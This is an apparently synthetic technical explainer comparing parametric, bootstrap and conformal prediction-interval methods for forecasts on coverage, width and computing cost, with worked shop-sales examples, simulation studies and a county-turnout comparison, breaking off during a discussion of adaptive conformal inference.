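# Comparing prediction-interval methods for forecasts on coverage, width and computing cost

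## Prediction intervals and the three ways they are judged

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster gives for one future value, along with the probability that the value will fall inside it. A shop that expects to sell 500 units of a product next month might give a 90% prediction interval of 420 to 580. The figure of 500 is the point forecast, and the model that produces it is the base forecaster. The interval indicates how far off the point forecast may be. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes a sales manager who asks for one target figure but still has to weigh unsold stock against lost sales.

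Some forecasting books call these ranges confidence intervals, which can cause confusion. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the shop's average monthly demand. A prediction interval is a range for a future value, such as next month's sales, so it must also allow for that month's random variation.

Forecasters have two main ways of calculating a prediction interval. Parametric methods assume that forecast errors follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one, and derive the interval from it. Conformal methods rank past forecast errors and use the ranking to set the interval, without assuming a distribution. Studies compare the two on how often the intervals contain the outcome, how wide they are and how much computing they take.

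### Coverage

The probability attached to an interval is its nominal level, written 1 − α. At 90%, α is 0.1, and the forecaster accepts one miss in ten. Empirical coverage is the share of test outcomes that fell inside their intervals. If the shop issues 200 intervals at a nominal 90% and 168 of them contain the sales figure, empirical coverage is 84%. Chance would rarely produce a shortfall that large, because the standard error for 200 independent trials is only about 2 percentage points.

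High coverage is easy to get, because an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity contains every outcome. A forecaster could match a nominal level of 90% without forecasting anything, by issuing that interval nine times in ten and an arbitrary single number the tenth time.

Averaging can also hide poor coverage in some cases. Suppose the shop's intervals for daily sales contain the outcome on every weekday but on only 65% of Saturdays and Sundays. Their marginal coverage, the average over all cases, is then 90%. Their conditional coverage, the coverage within one kind of case, is 65% for weekends, and a manager who has to staff the weekend needs that figure.

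Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, point out that intervals of finite length cannot have the right conditional coverage at every value of the predictors unless the forecaster also assumes something about the data and the model. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) treats this impossibility as an established result. A comparison can still check coverage within a few broad groups, usually calm and turbulent periods and different forecast horizons. The horizon is the number of steps between when the forecast is made and the value forecast.

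### Width and the interval score

Width is the upper end of the interval minus the lower end, here 580 − 420 = 160 units. Like coverage, width is not enough on its own to judge an interval. A point forecast is in effect an interval of zero width, but Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* that a continuous quantity has zero probability of landing exactly on the forecast.

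Forecasters judge coverage and width together. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, and sharpness means that the forecast is concentrated, which for an interval means narrow. If two methods have equal coverage, the one with narrower intervals is better. But this rule doesn't determine which method is better when one covers 91% of outcomes with a width of 170 and another covers 88% with a width of 150.

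The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, puts both on one scale. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y fell outside the interval)

with a distance of zero if y fell inside. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. They put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. Applied studies such as Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, leave the sign out, and lower is better.

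If the shop sells 560 units, the interval from 420 to 580 contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 160. A second forecaster's 90% interval, from 460 to 540, is only 80 units wide but misses by 20. With α at 0.1, the multiplier 2/α is 20, so the penalty is 20 × 20 = 400 and the score is 480, three times as bad. If the shop had sold 530 units, the narrower interval would have scored better, with 80 against 160. It scores worse once the outcome lies more than 4 units outside its limits, because the penalty then exceeds the 80 units it saved in width (4 × 20 = 80).

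The multiplier 2/α is the only value that gives a forecaster the lowest expected score for issuing the true limits, which for a 90% interval are the 5% and 95% points of the distribution. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the width every time and reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the outcome lies above the limit. These effects balance when the outcome exceeds the limit with probability α/2. For a 90% interval, the penalty falls by 20 and the probability is 5%. The same reasoning fixes the lower limit. Statisticians call a score proper when issuing the true limits minimises its expected value.

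Gneiting and Raftery illustrate the score with a simulated series whose next value is easy or hard to predict depending on the current one. They computed 100,000 one-step 95% intervals by each of three methods, and all three covered between 94.98% and 95.08% of outcomes. Fixed limits from the long-run distribution of the series gave an average width of 5.45 and an average score of 16.09, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. Limits from the true distribution given the current value gave an average width of 4.00 and a score of 9.55. The third method had the smallest average width, 3.79, but its score of 10.64 was worse than the second method's because its intervals shrink to a single point when the series is hardest to predict.

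### The parametric interval

The commonest way to compute an interval, according to Chatfield, is a formula that takes the fitted model as true:

point forecast ± z × σₕ

Here σₕ is the estimated standard deviation of the forecast errors h steps ahead, and z is a number from the normal distribution, 1.645 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% one. If the shop's one-month forecast errors have a standard deviation of 48.6 units, 1.645 × 48.6 is about 80, which gives the interval from 420 to 580.

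How σₕ grows with the horizon depends on the model. In a random walk, the simplest case, each month's value equals the last month's value plus an independent random shock. The best forecast for any future month is the current value, and the error h months ahead is the sum of h shocks. Variances of independent shocks add, so the variance is h times the one-month variance and the standard deviation grows with the square root of h. Four months ahead, the shop's standard deviation is twice the one-month value, or 97.2, and the interval runs from 340 to 660.

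Forecasters have often applied this square-root rule to other models, where it is wrong. *An inappropriate prediction interval* (1990) warns against this mistake, as does Chatfield. Simple exponential smoothing, for example, forms each forecast as a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast. If the latest observation has weight a, the forecast-error variance h steps ahead is 1 + (h − 1)a² times the one-step variance. With a = 0.3, the standard deviation is only 13% larger four months ahead than one month ahead, whereas the square-root rule would double it.

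Even with the right formula, parametric intervals tend to be too narrow. Chatfield reports that analysts typically find more than 5% of outcomes outside their 95% intervals, and lists several reasons: the errors may have heavier tails than the normal curve, the analyst may have picked the wrong model or estimated its parameters badly, and the process may change after the model is fitted. Models also tend to have smaller errors on the data used to fit them than on new data. When Faraway and Chatfield fitted a set of neural networks to a well-known airline data series, the errors on new data typically had about twice the standard deviation of the fitting errors. At that ratio, a nominal 90% interval based on the fitting errors would contain only about 59% of normally distributed outcomes. Chatfield still generally preferred the formula where one exists, because it is simple.

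The bootstrap interval replaces the normal curve with the model's own past errors. The forecaster draws from these errors at random, with replacement, and runs the model forward many times with the drawn errors as shocks. The 90% interval is the range that holds the middle 90% of the simulated values. It still depends on the fitted model, and Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) add in *pintervals* that bootstrap methods tend to understate the variance.

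### Split conformal prediction

In 1971 Williams and Goodman tried a method similar to the modern conformal interval. As Chatfield recounts, they fitted a forecasting method to the first part of a monthly series on business telephone lines, recorded its errors on the later part, and set the interval limits directly from the observed distribution of those errors, which looked more like a skewed gamma distribution than a normal one. The results were promising, but few people adopted the method, presumably because it required too much computing power for the time.

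Split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002, also uses errors on held-out data. It adds an exact rule for choosing among them and a proof of the coverage that follows. In the form that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give for ordinary regression data, adapted here to a series in time, the steps are these:

1. Split the past data in two. With a time series the earlier part is for fitting and the later part is the calibration set, so that no later observation enters the fit.
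2. Fit the base forecaster to the earlier part only.
3. Forecast each of the n values in the calibration set and record the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome regardless of sign.
4. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Add that error to the new point forecast for the upper limit, and subtract it for the lower limit.

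Suppose the shop's 19 calibration errors, in order of size, are 3, 7, 9, 14, 18, 21, 26, 30, 33, 37, 41, 46, 50, 55, 61, 66, 72, 78 and 131 units. At 90% the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the eighteenth error is 78, so the interval for next month is 500 ± 78, or 422 to 578. A normal interval computed from the same errors would be 500 ± 85. If the worst error had been 400 units instead of 131, the conformal interval would stay the same, while the normal one would widen to ± 166. The conformal rule uses only the rank of the worst error, so it is robust to one freak month, but its interval doesn't show how large a miss can be.

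The guarantee comes from ranking the new forecast's error, which is not yet known, together with the 19 old ones. If the new error is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It is therefore among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, or 90%. In that case it is no larger than the eighteenth smallest old error, so the outcome lies inside the interval. In general, with n old errors, the probability is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α. Lei and colleagues also proved that, if no two errors tie, rounding up adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the coverage.

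The coverage holds even if the base forecaster is bad, although its large errors make the intervals wide. The argument also works for small samples, but it needs a minimum number of calibration errors. At 90% coverage the minimum is nine. With only eight, the rule uses the ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so the interval is infinite. At 99% the minimum is 99 errors, which is more than eight years of monthly data.

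The guarantee covers only the marginal probability, and the basic method gives every forecast the same width, whether the month is easy or hard to predict. A forecaster can calibrate separately within groups, as Randahl and colleagues describe, but each group then needs enough past errors of its own. For forecasts several steps ahead, Sabashvili likewise keeps a separate set of errors for each horizon. The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of calibration errors. With 19 independent errors, the true coverage of a particular interval varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points takes roughly 200 errors.

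### When the ranking argument fails

"No different in kind" means that the values are exchangeable. Random values are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card affects what can come next, because every order of the same cards is equally likely.

Time series are rarely exchangeable, because their order carries information. For example, if sales climb each month and the forecasts fall further behind each time, the errors grow. The newest error then tends to be the largest, so its rank is no longer equally likely to be anything from 1 to n + 1.

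Stocker and colleagues illustrate dependence with daily temperature. If the calibration errors come from a long mild spell and the new forecast is made just after a sudden heat spike, the next day will probably be hot too, and the forecast error is likely to exceed nearly all the calibration errors. Their example of sudden change is a website whose traffic permanently triples after a viral video on December 1. Errors from January to November are then unrelated to the errors that follow. Share prices present a related problem. Days of large movement cluster together, so an interval width calibrated in a calm period is too small in a panic. Diaz-Martinez, Wang and Moraga warn in *Conformal Prediction Tools in R* that classic conformal methods can systematically under-cover when applied to time series.

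How much this matters depends on which of these faults is present. Only the errors have to be exchangeable, so a base forecaster that captures the trend and the seasons can leave errors that are close to exchangeable even though the sales themselves are not. Stocker and colleagues also give a lower bound on coverage for series that depend on their past. It equals the nominal level minus a slack, which is small when the process is stable over time and its dependence on the past fades quickly. They conclude that split conformal prediction remains approximately valid for such series, and that a shift in the distribution is the real danger. Adaptive conformal methods are meant to handle such shifts by reweighting or refreshing the old errors, or by moving the target level after each hit or miss.

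Parametric intervals have the same problem. A standard deviation estimated from January to November is as useless in December as a ranked error from the same months. The difference is that the parametric formula only ever guaranteed coverage if the assumed model was right.

### Computing cost

Producing an interval takes three steps, and methods that need equally little computation in one step can differ greatly in another. Fitting estimates the base forecaster from past data, calibrating turns past errors into a width, and issuing is whatever work remains for each new forecast.

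A parametric interval needs one model fit, which also gives the standard deviation. Issuing each interval then takes one multiplication and two additions. Split conformal prediction, in the simple form above, also needs one fit, plus n forecasts and a sort, and Lei and colleagues say its total computation is that of the fitting step. However, the observations in the calibration set can no longer be used to fit the model. A bootstrap interval takes little computation to calibrate but a lot to issue, because every new forecast needs hundreds or thousands of simulated futures.

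Full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, does not split the data. For each possible value of the outcome, the forecaster adds that value to the data, refits the model, and keeps the value if its error does not rank too high among the rest. With 100 trial values and 50 forecasts, this takes 5,000 fits, while the split version needs one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents it as useful mainly when it is essential to get the most from limited data.

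In forecasting, calibration can take more computing than any other step, even for the split version. A forecaster who wants calibration errors like those in real use moves through the calibration period one date at a time, refitting the model before each forecast. A hundred calibration errors then require a hundred fits. This takes little computing for exponential smoothing on one short series, but a lot for a large neural network or for a retailer with thousands of products.

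## Independent errors with a known distribution

The simplest test of an interval method is a case where the right answer is known from theory. Suppose the point forecasts are right on average and their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The ideal 90% interval is then the forecast ± 1.645σ, which is 3.29σ wide, and no other interval with 90% coverage is narrower. A forecaster who doesn't know σ has to learn the size of the errors from a limited sample, so their 90% intervals will be wider than 3.29σ on average.

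### The price in width

With 19 calibration errors, split conformal prediction uses the eighteenth smallest absolute error as its half-width. For normal errors, this half-width averages 1.737σ, so the interval is on average 5.6% wider than the ideal one. With 99 errors, the method uses the ninetieth smallest, and the excess drops to 1.1%. The excess arises because large errors are spread out more thinly than small ones, so overshooting the target coverage by a given amount widens the interval more than undershooting it by the same amount narrows it.

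A forecaster who knows that the errors are normal, but not how large they are, also needs wider intervals than the ideal. Putting a standard deviation estimated from 19 errors into the usual formula gives only 88.4% coverage, because the estimate is sometimes too small. Replacing 1.645 with the corresponding figure from Student's t distribution, which is 1.729 for 19 errors, allows for the uncertainty in the estimate and restores exactly 90% coverage. The intervals are then 3.8% wider than the ideal with 19 errors and 0.7% wider with 99. Not knowing the shape of the distribution therefore adds less than 2 percentage points to the width with 19 errors and less than half a point with 99.

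The gap is larger at high nominal levels. For a 99% interval from 99 errors, split conformal prediction has to use the largest error, and its intervals are about 6.5% too wide on average, compared with 1.7% for the t interval.

These figures assume that the base forecaster is already perfect. In practice, the observations in the calibration set are missing from the data used to fit it, and this is often the larger cost. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, derive an approximation for the expected width that separates the two costs. For normal errors and a 90% interval, it works out to

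expected width ÷ ideal width ≈ 1 + 1.06/(n₂ + 2) + E/2

where n₂ is the number of calibration errors and E is the mean squared distance between the fitted forecast and the best possible one, in units of σ². The second term is the calibration cost and the third is the fitting cost. For a linear regression with d coefficients fitted to n₁ observations, under the standard conditions that they assume, E is d/(n₁ − d − 1).

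Suppose a regression has five coefficients and there are 100 observations. If a conformal interval uses 51 observations for fitting and 49 for calibration, fitting adds 5.6% to the ideal width and calibration adds 2.1%. A parametric interval can use all 100 observations both to fit the regression, which adds 2.7%, and to estimate σ, which adds 0.7%. The conformal interval is thus wider by about 4 percentage points of the ideal width, and nearly 3 of those points come from fitting the regression to half the data.

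When the data are split evenly, the loss from calibration is larger for a forecaster with one or two parameters, but the loss from fitting on less data overtakes it once the regression has more than about four coefficients. Most forecasting models in current use, and certainly neural networks, have well over four parameters.

Das and colleagues checked their theory on simulated data, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. For linear regression with five predictors, the intervals were shortest when fitting and calibration received about the same number of observations. More flexible models needed a larger share of the data for fitting. With 2,000 observations, the best share was about 91% for a kernel smoother, which forecasts by averaging the outcomes of similar cases, and about 93% for a small neural network. The common default of an even split makes the intervals for such models wider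 than necessary.

*Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (Wu, Leisen and Rubio, 2025) measures how much splitting the data widens prediction intervals. It compares split conformal prediction with full conformal prediction, which sets no data aside, on simulated outcomes between 0 and 1, such as proportions. In one scenario, with a correctly specified five-parameter model, the split intervals were 11% wider with 50 observations, 2.6% wider with 100 and 0.3% wider with 1,000.

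Rounding the rank causes more than half of the 11% extra width. An even split of 50 observations leaves 25 calibration errors, and the method uses the twenty-fourth smallest, which gives 24/26 or 92.3% coverage instead of 90%. Measured coverage was 92.4%. Wu and colleagues also fitted a model with eight parameters to the same kind of data, and its split intervals were 31% wider than the full ones. The number of calibration errors and the rounding were the same, so the additional 20 points must come from fitting more parameters to 25 observations.

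They also ran a bootstrap built on a beta regression, a standard parametric model for proportions. When that model was correct, its intervals from 50 observations covered 89.4% of outcomes with an average width of 0.619. Split conformal intervals around the same type of model, in the version Wu and colleagues recommend, covered 92.4% with an average width of 0.741. Full conformal intervals covered 90.3% with an average width of 0.634. In small samples, a correct parametric model therefore gives narrower intervals than split conformal prediction, while full conformal prediction gives intervals nearly as narrow as the parametric model's but requires refitting many times.

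*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) likewise attributes the loss of precision in split conformal prediction to the smaller fitting sample. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, in some settings this loss disappears with enough data, and the split interval becomes no wider than the ideal one. The amount of data needed depends on the nominal level. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) studies a variant that estimates the two limits directly and then corrects them on calibration data. Its bound on the excess width contains a term proportional to 1/(nα²), where n is the number of fitting observations and α is one minus the nominal level, so going from a 90% to a 99% interval multiplies this term by 100.

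A forecaster can avoid most of the fitting loss by moving through past dates, refitting the model at each one to collect calibration errors, and then fitting the final model to the whole series. This gives narrower intervals but takes more computing time.

### When the normal assumption is wrong

The parametric interval was better in these cases because its assumption was true. Suppose instead that the errors follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is often used to model data with occasional very large errors. Its standard deviation is √3, or 1.73. A forecaster who knows this figure but assumes a normal shape issues 90% intervals of ± 1.645 × 1.73 = ± 2.85. The true 5% and 95% points are ± 2.35, so these intervals are 21% too wide and contain 93.5% of outcomes.

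At a nominal 99%, the normal interval is too narrow instead of too wide. Its limits are ± 4.46, while the true limits are ± 5.84, so it covers only 97.9% of outcomes. The remaining 2.1% is more than twice the nominal 1%.

| Nominal level | Coverage of the normal interval | Its width compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.7% | 36% too wide |
| 90% | 93.5% | 21% too wide |
| 95% | 95.7% | 7% too wide |
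| 99% | 97.9% | 24% too narrow |

The rare large errors inflate the standard deviation, and most errors are smaller than a normal distribution with that standard deviation would produce. Normal intervals are therefore too wide at lower nominal levels and too narrow at higher ones, with correct coverage at a nominal level of about 96.4%. Someone who tested only 95% intervals on such data would find coverage of 95.7% and might well conclude that the normal assumption was fine.

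At 90%, the normal interval's expected interval score is only 2.4% worse than the ideal interval's, because the extra width also prevents some misses. At 99%, it is 7% worse.

Split conformal prediction keeps the right coverage at every level here, but heavy tails increase its excess width. With 19 past errors, its 90% intervals are on average about 16% wider than the ideal, and with 99 they are less than 3% wider. A 99% interval needs at least 99 errors, and with only that many, the largest error varies so much that the average interval is more than a third too wide. Unless many more past errors are available, the forecaster has to choose between a normal interval that misses too often and a conformal one that is far wider than necessary.

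### How far measured coverage can stray

Split conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage only on average over calibration sets. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives exactly how coverage varies between sets.

With n calibration errors, the method picks the error at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The true coverage of the resulting interval is the probability that a new absolute error is no larger than the one it picked. To find it, replace each calibration error with the share of the error distribution that lies below it. If the errors are independent and no two are equal, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. True coverage is the k-th smallest of them, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a standard distribution called

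Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The distribution of coverage has mean k/(n + 1), which is the conformal guarantee, and variance c(1 − c)/(n + 2), where c is that mean. The distribution does not depend on the base forecaster or the type of error.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives poor coverage. With 19 errors and 90% nominal coverage, the true coverage is below 85% for one calibration set in five and below 80% for one in twelve. With 99 errors, it is below 85% for about one set in sixteen.

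Marques uses the distribution to calculate how many calibration errors a forecaster needs. With 128 errors, the long-run coverage of a 90% interval has a 95% probability of being within 5 percentage points of 90%. Getting within 1 point with the same probability takes 3,448 errors, and few monthly or even daily series are that long.

The coverage of parametric intervals also varies from sample to sample, because the estimated standard deviation does. With 19 normal errors, the true coverage of the t interval has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, against 6.5 for the conformal interval. The parametric method varies a little less, again because it uses the shape of the distribution.

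A study that measures coverage adds a second source of error, since it checks the intervals against a limited number of test outcomes. Suppose it runs R independent replications, each with n new calibration errors and m new test outcomes. The standard error of its average coverage is then

√( c(1 − c) × [1/m + (1 − 1/m)/(n + 2)] / R )

The first term in the square brackets comes from the test outcomes and the second from the calibration set. With 99 calibration errors, 100 test outcomes and a single replication, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. Increasing the test set to 10,000 only reduces it to 3.0 points, because all the outcomes depend on the same calibration set. Treating them as 10,000 independent trials would give a standard error of 0.3 points, which is ten times too small. Drawing a new calibration set for each of 1,000 replications, with 100 test outcomes each, reduces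 the standard error to 0.13 points. This calculation is the basis for choosing the number of replications in a simulation.

In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, each replication had one test outcome, so the formula for the standard error reduces to √(0.09/R). This gives 0.95 percentage points for 1,000 replications, and they report standard errors between 0.7 and 1.0. Their coverage figures for 100 observations or more are therefore too imprecise to distinguish methods whose coverage differs by one point.

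The same calculation can be used to check software. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends comparing the average coverage over many trials with the theoretical value, and treats a mismatch as a likely sign of a bug, such as a wrong rank.

### Four methods on county turnout

Randahl and colleagues compared parametric, bootstrap and conformal intervals in January 2026, using their R package, pintervals. Their simulation used real data on voter turnout by county in the 2016 US presidential election. The point forecasts came from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and each county's forecast came from a model fitted to all the other counties. In each of 1,000 runs, they randomly divided the counties into two halves of about 1,550, calibrated the intervals on one half and measured coverage on the other.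 The nominal level was always 90%.

The average coverage was 90.7% for intervals based on a normal distribution, 90.3% for a logistic distribution, 89.9% for split conformal prediction and 89.8% for the bootstrap. In individual runs, coverage typically differed from 90% by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points for every method. This is consistent with the Beta law, which predicts an average difference of 0.86 points for split conformal prediction with 1,554 calibration errors and 1,554 test outcomes.

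Averaging over 1,000 random divisions leaves a Monte Carlo error of only about 0.03 points, so the differences between the four methods are real for this dataset, though too small to matter to most users. The order fits the heavy-tail example above. The normal interval covers too much at 90%, and the logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, comes closer. If heavy tails are the reason, the normal interval might cover too little at 99%, but Randahl and colleagues didn't test other levels.

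For split conformal prediction with this many errors, theory predicts average coverage of 90.03%. The reported 89.9% is lower by somewhat more than chance would usually produce. The gap has no practical importance, and its cause is unclear.

Dividing the counties at random also makes them exchangeable, unlike the observations in most time series. The comparison therefore measures how the methods perform when the conformal assumption holds, and the choice of method then hardly affects the average.

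Differences between types of county are much larger than the averages show. Randahl and colleagues repeated the exercise, measuring coverage separately in the four census regions. They added three conformal methods that take location into account. Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each region on its own errors. The clustered version starts from smaller areas, the census divisions, and pools those with similar errors. The distance-weighted version gives more weight to errors from nearby counties. The last column of the table gives the average distance of coverage from 90% across the four regions, in percentage points.

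| Method | All | Midwest | Northeast | South | West | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.7% | 95.6% | 93.7% | 88.2% | 85.1% | 4.0 |
| Logistic | 90.3% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% | 84.9% | 4.0 |
| Split conformal | 89.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.7% | 4.0 |
| Bootstrap | 89.8% | 94.8% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 4.0 |
| Mondrian | 89.7% | 89.8% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 2.2 |
| Clustered | 89.5% | 90.4% | 88.4% | 89.4% | 88.0% | 2.4 |
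| Distance-weighted | 90.1% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 88.3% | 2.8 |

The first four methods fail in the same regions and by nearly the same amount. Each estimates a single error distribution for the whole country, but turnout is evidently easier to predict in the Midwest than in the West. Using a normal distribution instead of ranked past errors changes the results by less than 1 point in any region, while the difference between regions is about 10 points.

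Mondrian calibration removes almost all of this. Average coverage in every region is within about a point of 90%. The average gap is larger, at 2.2 points, because it is calculated within each run and so includes chance variation. The Northeast, for example, has only about 110 counties in each half. By the Beta law, even perfect calibration within regions of these sizes would leave an average gap of about 2 points.

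Coverage is worse when Randahl and colleagues group the counties by actual turnout. Split conformal intervals covered 78.8% of counties with turnout below 50%, 95.5% of those between 50% and 60%, 93.2% of those between 60% and 65%, and 76.8% of those above 65%. The normal interval covered slightly more counties in the lowest and highest groups (80.4% and 77.9%), and the logistic and bootstrap intervals were similar. This is probably because the random forest averages over many counties, so its forecasts are too high where turnout is very low and too low where it is very high.

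They also tested a method designed for this problem, bin-conditional conformal prediction, which keeps separate errors for each turnout range. A new county's range isn't known in advance, so the method tests the possible outcomes in each range against that range's errors. The prediction is the set of all outcomes that pass, which may have gaps. This method covered between 89.4% and 89.9% in all four ranges. Filling the gaps to make one continuous interval raised coverage to about 91% in the two middle ranges.

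Intervals usually have to be wider to give coverage this even. Randahl and colleagues set out to evaluate both coverage and width, but they report no widths for these methods or for the four simpler ones. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the normal interval gained its additional 0.8 points of coverage by being noticeably wider than the conformal ones, or how much wider the bin-conditional intervals had to be to cover the extreme counties.

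## Five conformal methods on four simulated processes

The points of a time series are rarely exchangeable. In November 2025 Stocker and colleagues tested how conformal methods handle this, using simulated series whose true process is known.

Each series has 900 points. The first 300 fit the base forecaster, the next 300 are the calibration set, and the last 300 test the intervals. The target is 90%, and each of the four processes has 50 replications. The base forecaster is an autoregression, which forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of the last few values:

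forecast of Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + aₚYₜ₋ₚ

Stocker and colleagues fit the forecaster's coefficients by least squares on the first 300 points and then keep them fixed, so that any adaptation to change has to come from the interval method.

### The four processes

In all four, εₜ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

- AR(1): Yₜ = 0.8Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ
- ARMA(1,1): Yₜ = 0.5Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ + 0.4εₜ₋₁
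- Mean shift: Yₜ = μ₀ + εₜ up to point 600, and μ₀ + 1 + εₜ from point 601, the first test point
- Changing variance: Yₜ = εₜ√(0.3 + 0.5Yₜ₋₁² + 0.1)

The paper labels the last process GARCH(1,1), the standard model of volatility that comes in clusters. In that model, today's variance depends on yesterday's squared value and yesterday's variance, but the printed formula leaves out yesterday's variance. The 0.1 was probably meant to multiply it. As written, the 0.1 just adds to the constant, which gives the simpler ARCH(1) model.

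The two autoregressive processes are easier for the interval methods than they appear. Neighbouring values in the AR(1) series are strongly correlated, but a forecaster with the right coefficient subtracts 0.8Yₜ₋₁ and leaves only the independent noise εₜ. On the ARMA process, even an autoregression with a single lag leaves errors only 4% larger than the noise, with a correlation of about 0.18 between neighbouring errors. On both processes, the interval methods therefore work with almost the same independent normal errors as in the theoretical case, where the ideal 90% interval is 3.29 wide.

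### Weighted conformal prediction

Plain split conformal prediction gives every calibration error the same weight. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to errors that are likely to resemble the next one, which in a time series usually means recent ones. It has three steps after the forecaster is fitted:

1. Assign each calibration error sᵢ a weight wᵢ, and divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1.
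2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and add up their weights in that order.
3. Stop at the first error where the running total reaches 1 − α. That error is the half-width.

Stocker and colleagues tried three ways of weighting past errors. Exponential weights shrink by 1% with each step into the past. Linear weights rise steadily from the oldest error to the newest. A window gives equal weight to the last 50 errors and none to the rest.

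The original method, from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, has one more ingredient. The new forecast's own unknown error gets a weight of 1 and counts as infinitely large, so the normalised weights become

wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

This has the same role as the n + 1 in the ordinary conformal rank. The review's formula omits it, which matters most for the short window. With 50 errors, the original rule uses the 46th smallest and covers 46/51, or 90.2%, of exchangeable outcomes, while the review's rule uses the 45th and covers 88.2%.

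The extra weight also limits how quickly the method can discount old errors. With exponential weights and a long history, the new error's share of the total weight is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the decay factor. The interval is infinite if that share exceeds α, so a finite 90% interval needs ρ of at least 0.9. At ρ = 0.99, the total weight equals that of roughly 100 full-weight errors.

Barber and colleagues proved that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when the new error is swapped with each old one. For independent data with a sudden change k steps ago, this bound is ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, it is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 10 points after 230. At the moment of the change, the bound is 100 points, so it guarantees no coverage.

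### EnbPI

EnbPI, short for Ensemble Batch Prediction Intervals, replaces old errors with new ones. Xu and Xie proposed it in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Draw M samples with replacement from the past data and fit one copy of the forecaster to each.
2. For each past point, average the forecasts of only those copies whose sample happened to leave it out, and record the absolute error. With 300 points, a given sample omits a given point about 37% of the time, so 25 copies leave about nine for each point.
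3. For a new point, average all M forecasts and set the interval to this average ± the (1 − α) quantile of the recorded errors.
4. After every s new outcomes, add their s errors to the pool and drop the s oldest.

Because of the second step, EnbPI doesn't have to set data aside. Stocker and colleagues did not use this advantage. They trained 25 autoregressions on points 1 to 300 and took the starting errors from points 301 to 600, which none of the autoregressions had used. In effect, they tested split conformal prediction around an averaged forecaster, with a pool of errors that moves forward in time. They set s to 1, 10 and 100.

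### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021. It leaves the errors alone and changes the level at which it reads them. It starts with α₁ = α and, after each outcome, applies the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls the speed. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a hit raises the working level by 0.001 and a miss lowers it by 0.009. A lower level means a higher rank and a wider interval. Here is a run of five outcomes with 300 calibration errors:

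| Step | Working level αₜ | Rank of the error used | Outcome | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 271 | miss | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 274 | miss | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 277 | hit | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 277 | miss | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 279 | hit | 0.075 |

Nine hits undo one miss, so the level settles only when the method misses one outcome in ten. Adding up the updates over T steps makes this exact:

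share of misses − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁ at the last step) / (γT)

The working level can't drift far, because the interval is infinite and covers every outcome when the level is below zero, and is a single point that misses almost every outcome when the level is above one. The numerator therefore stays bounded, and the difference shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever process produced the data.

This guarantee applies to the long-run share of misses, not to any single interval, and infinite intervals can help to satisfy it. It is also too loose to be useful over 300 test points. The bound that Stocker and colleagues quote allows the share of misses to differ from 10% by 30 percentage points when γ is 0.01, and by more than 100 points when γ is 0.001.

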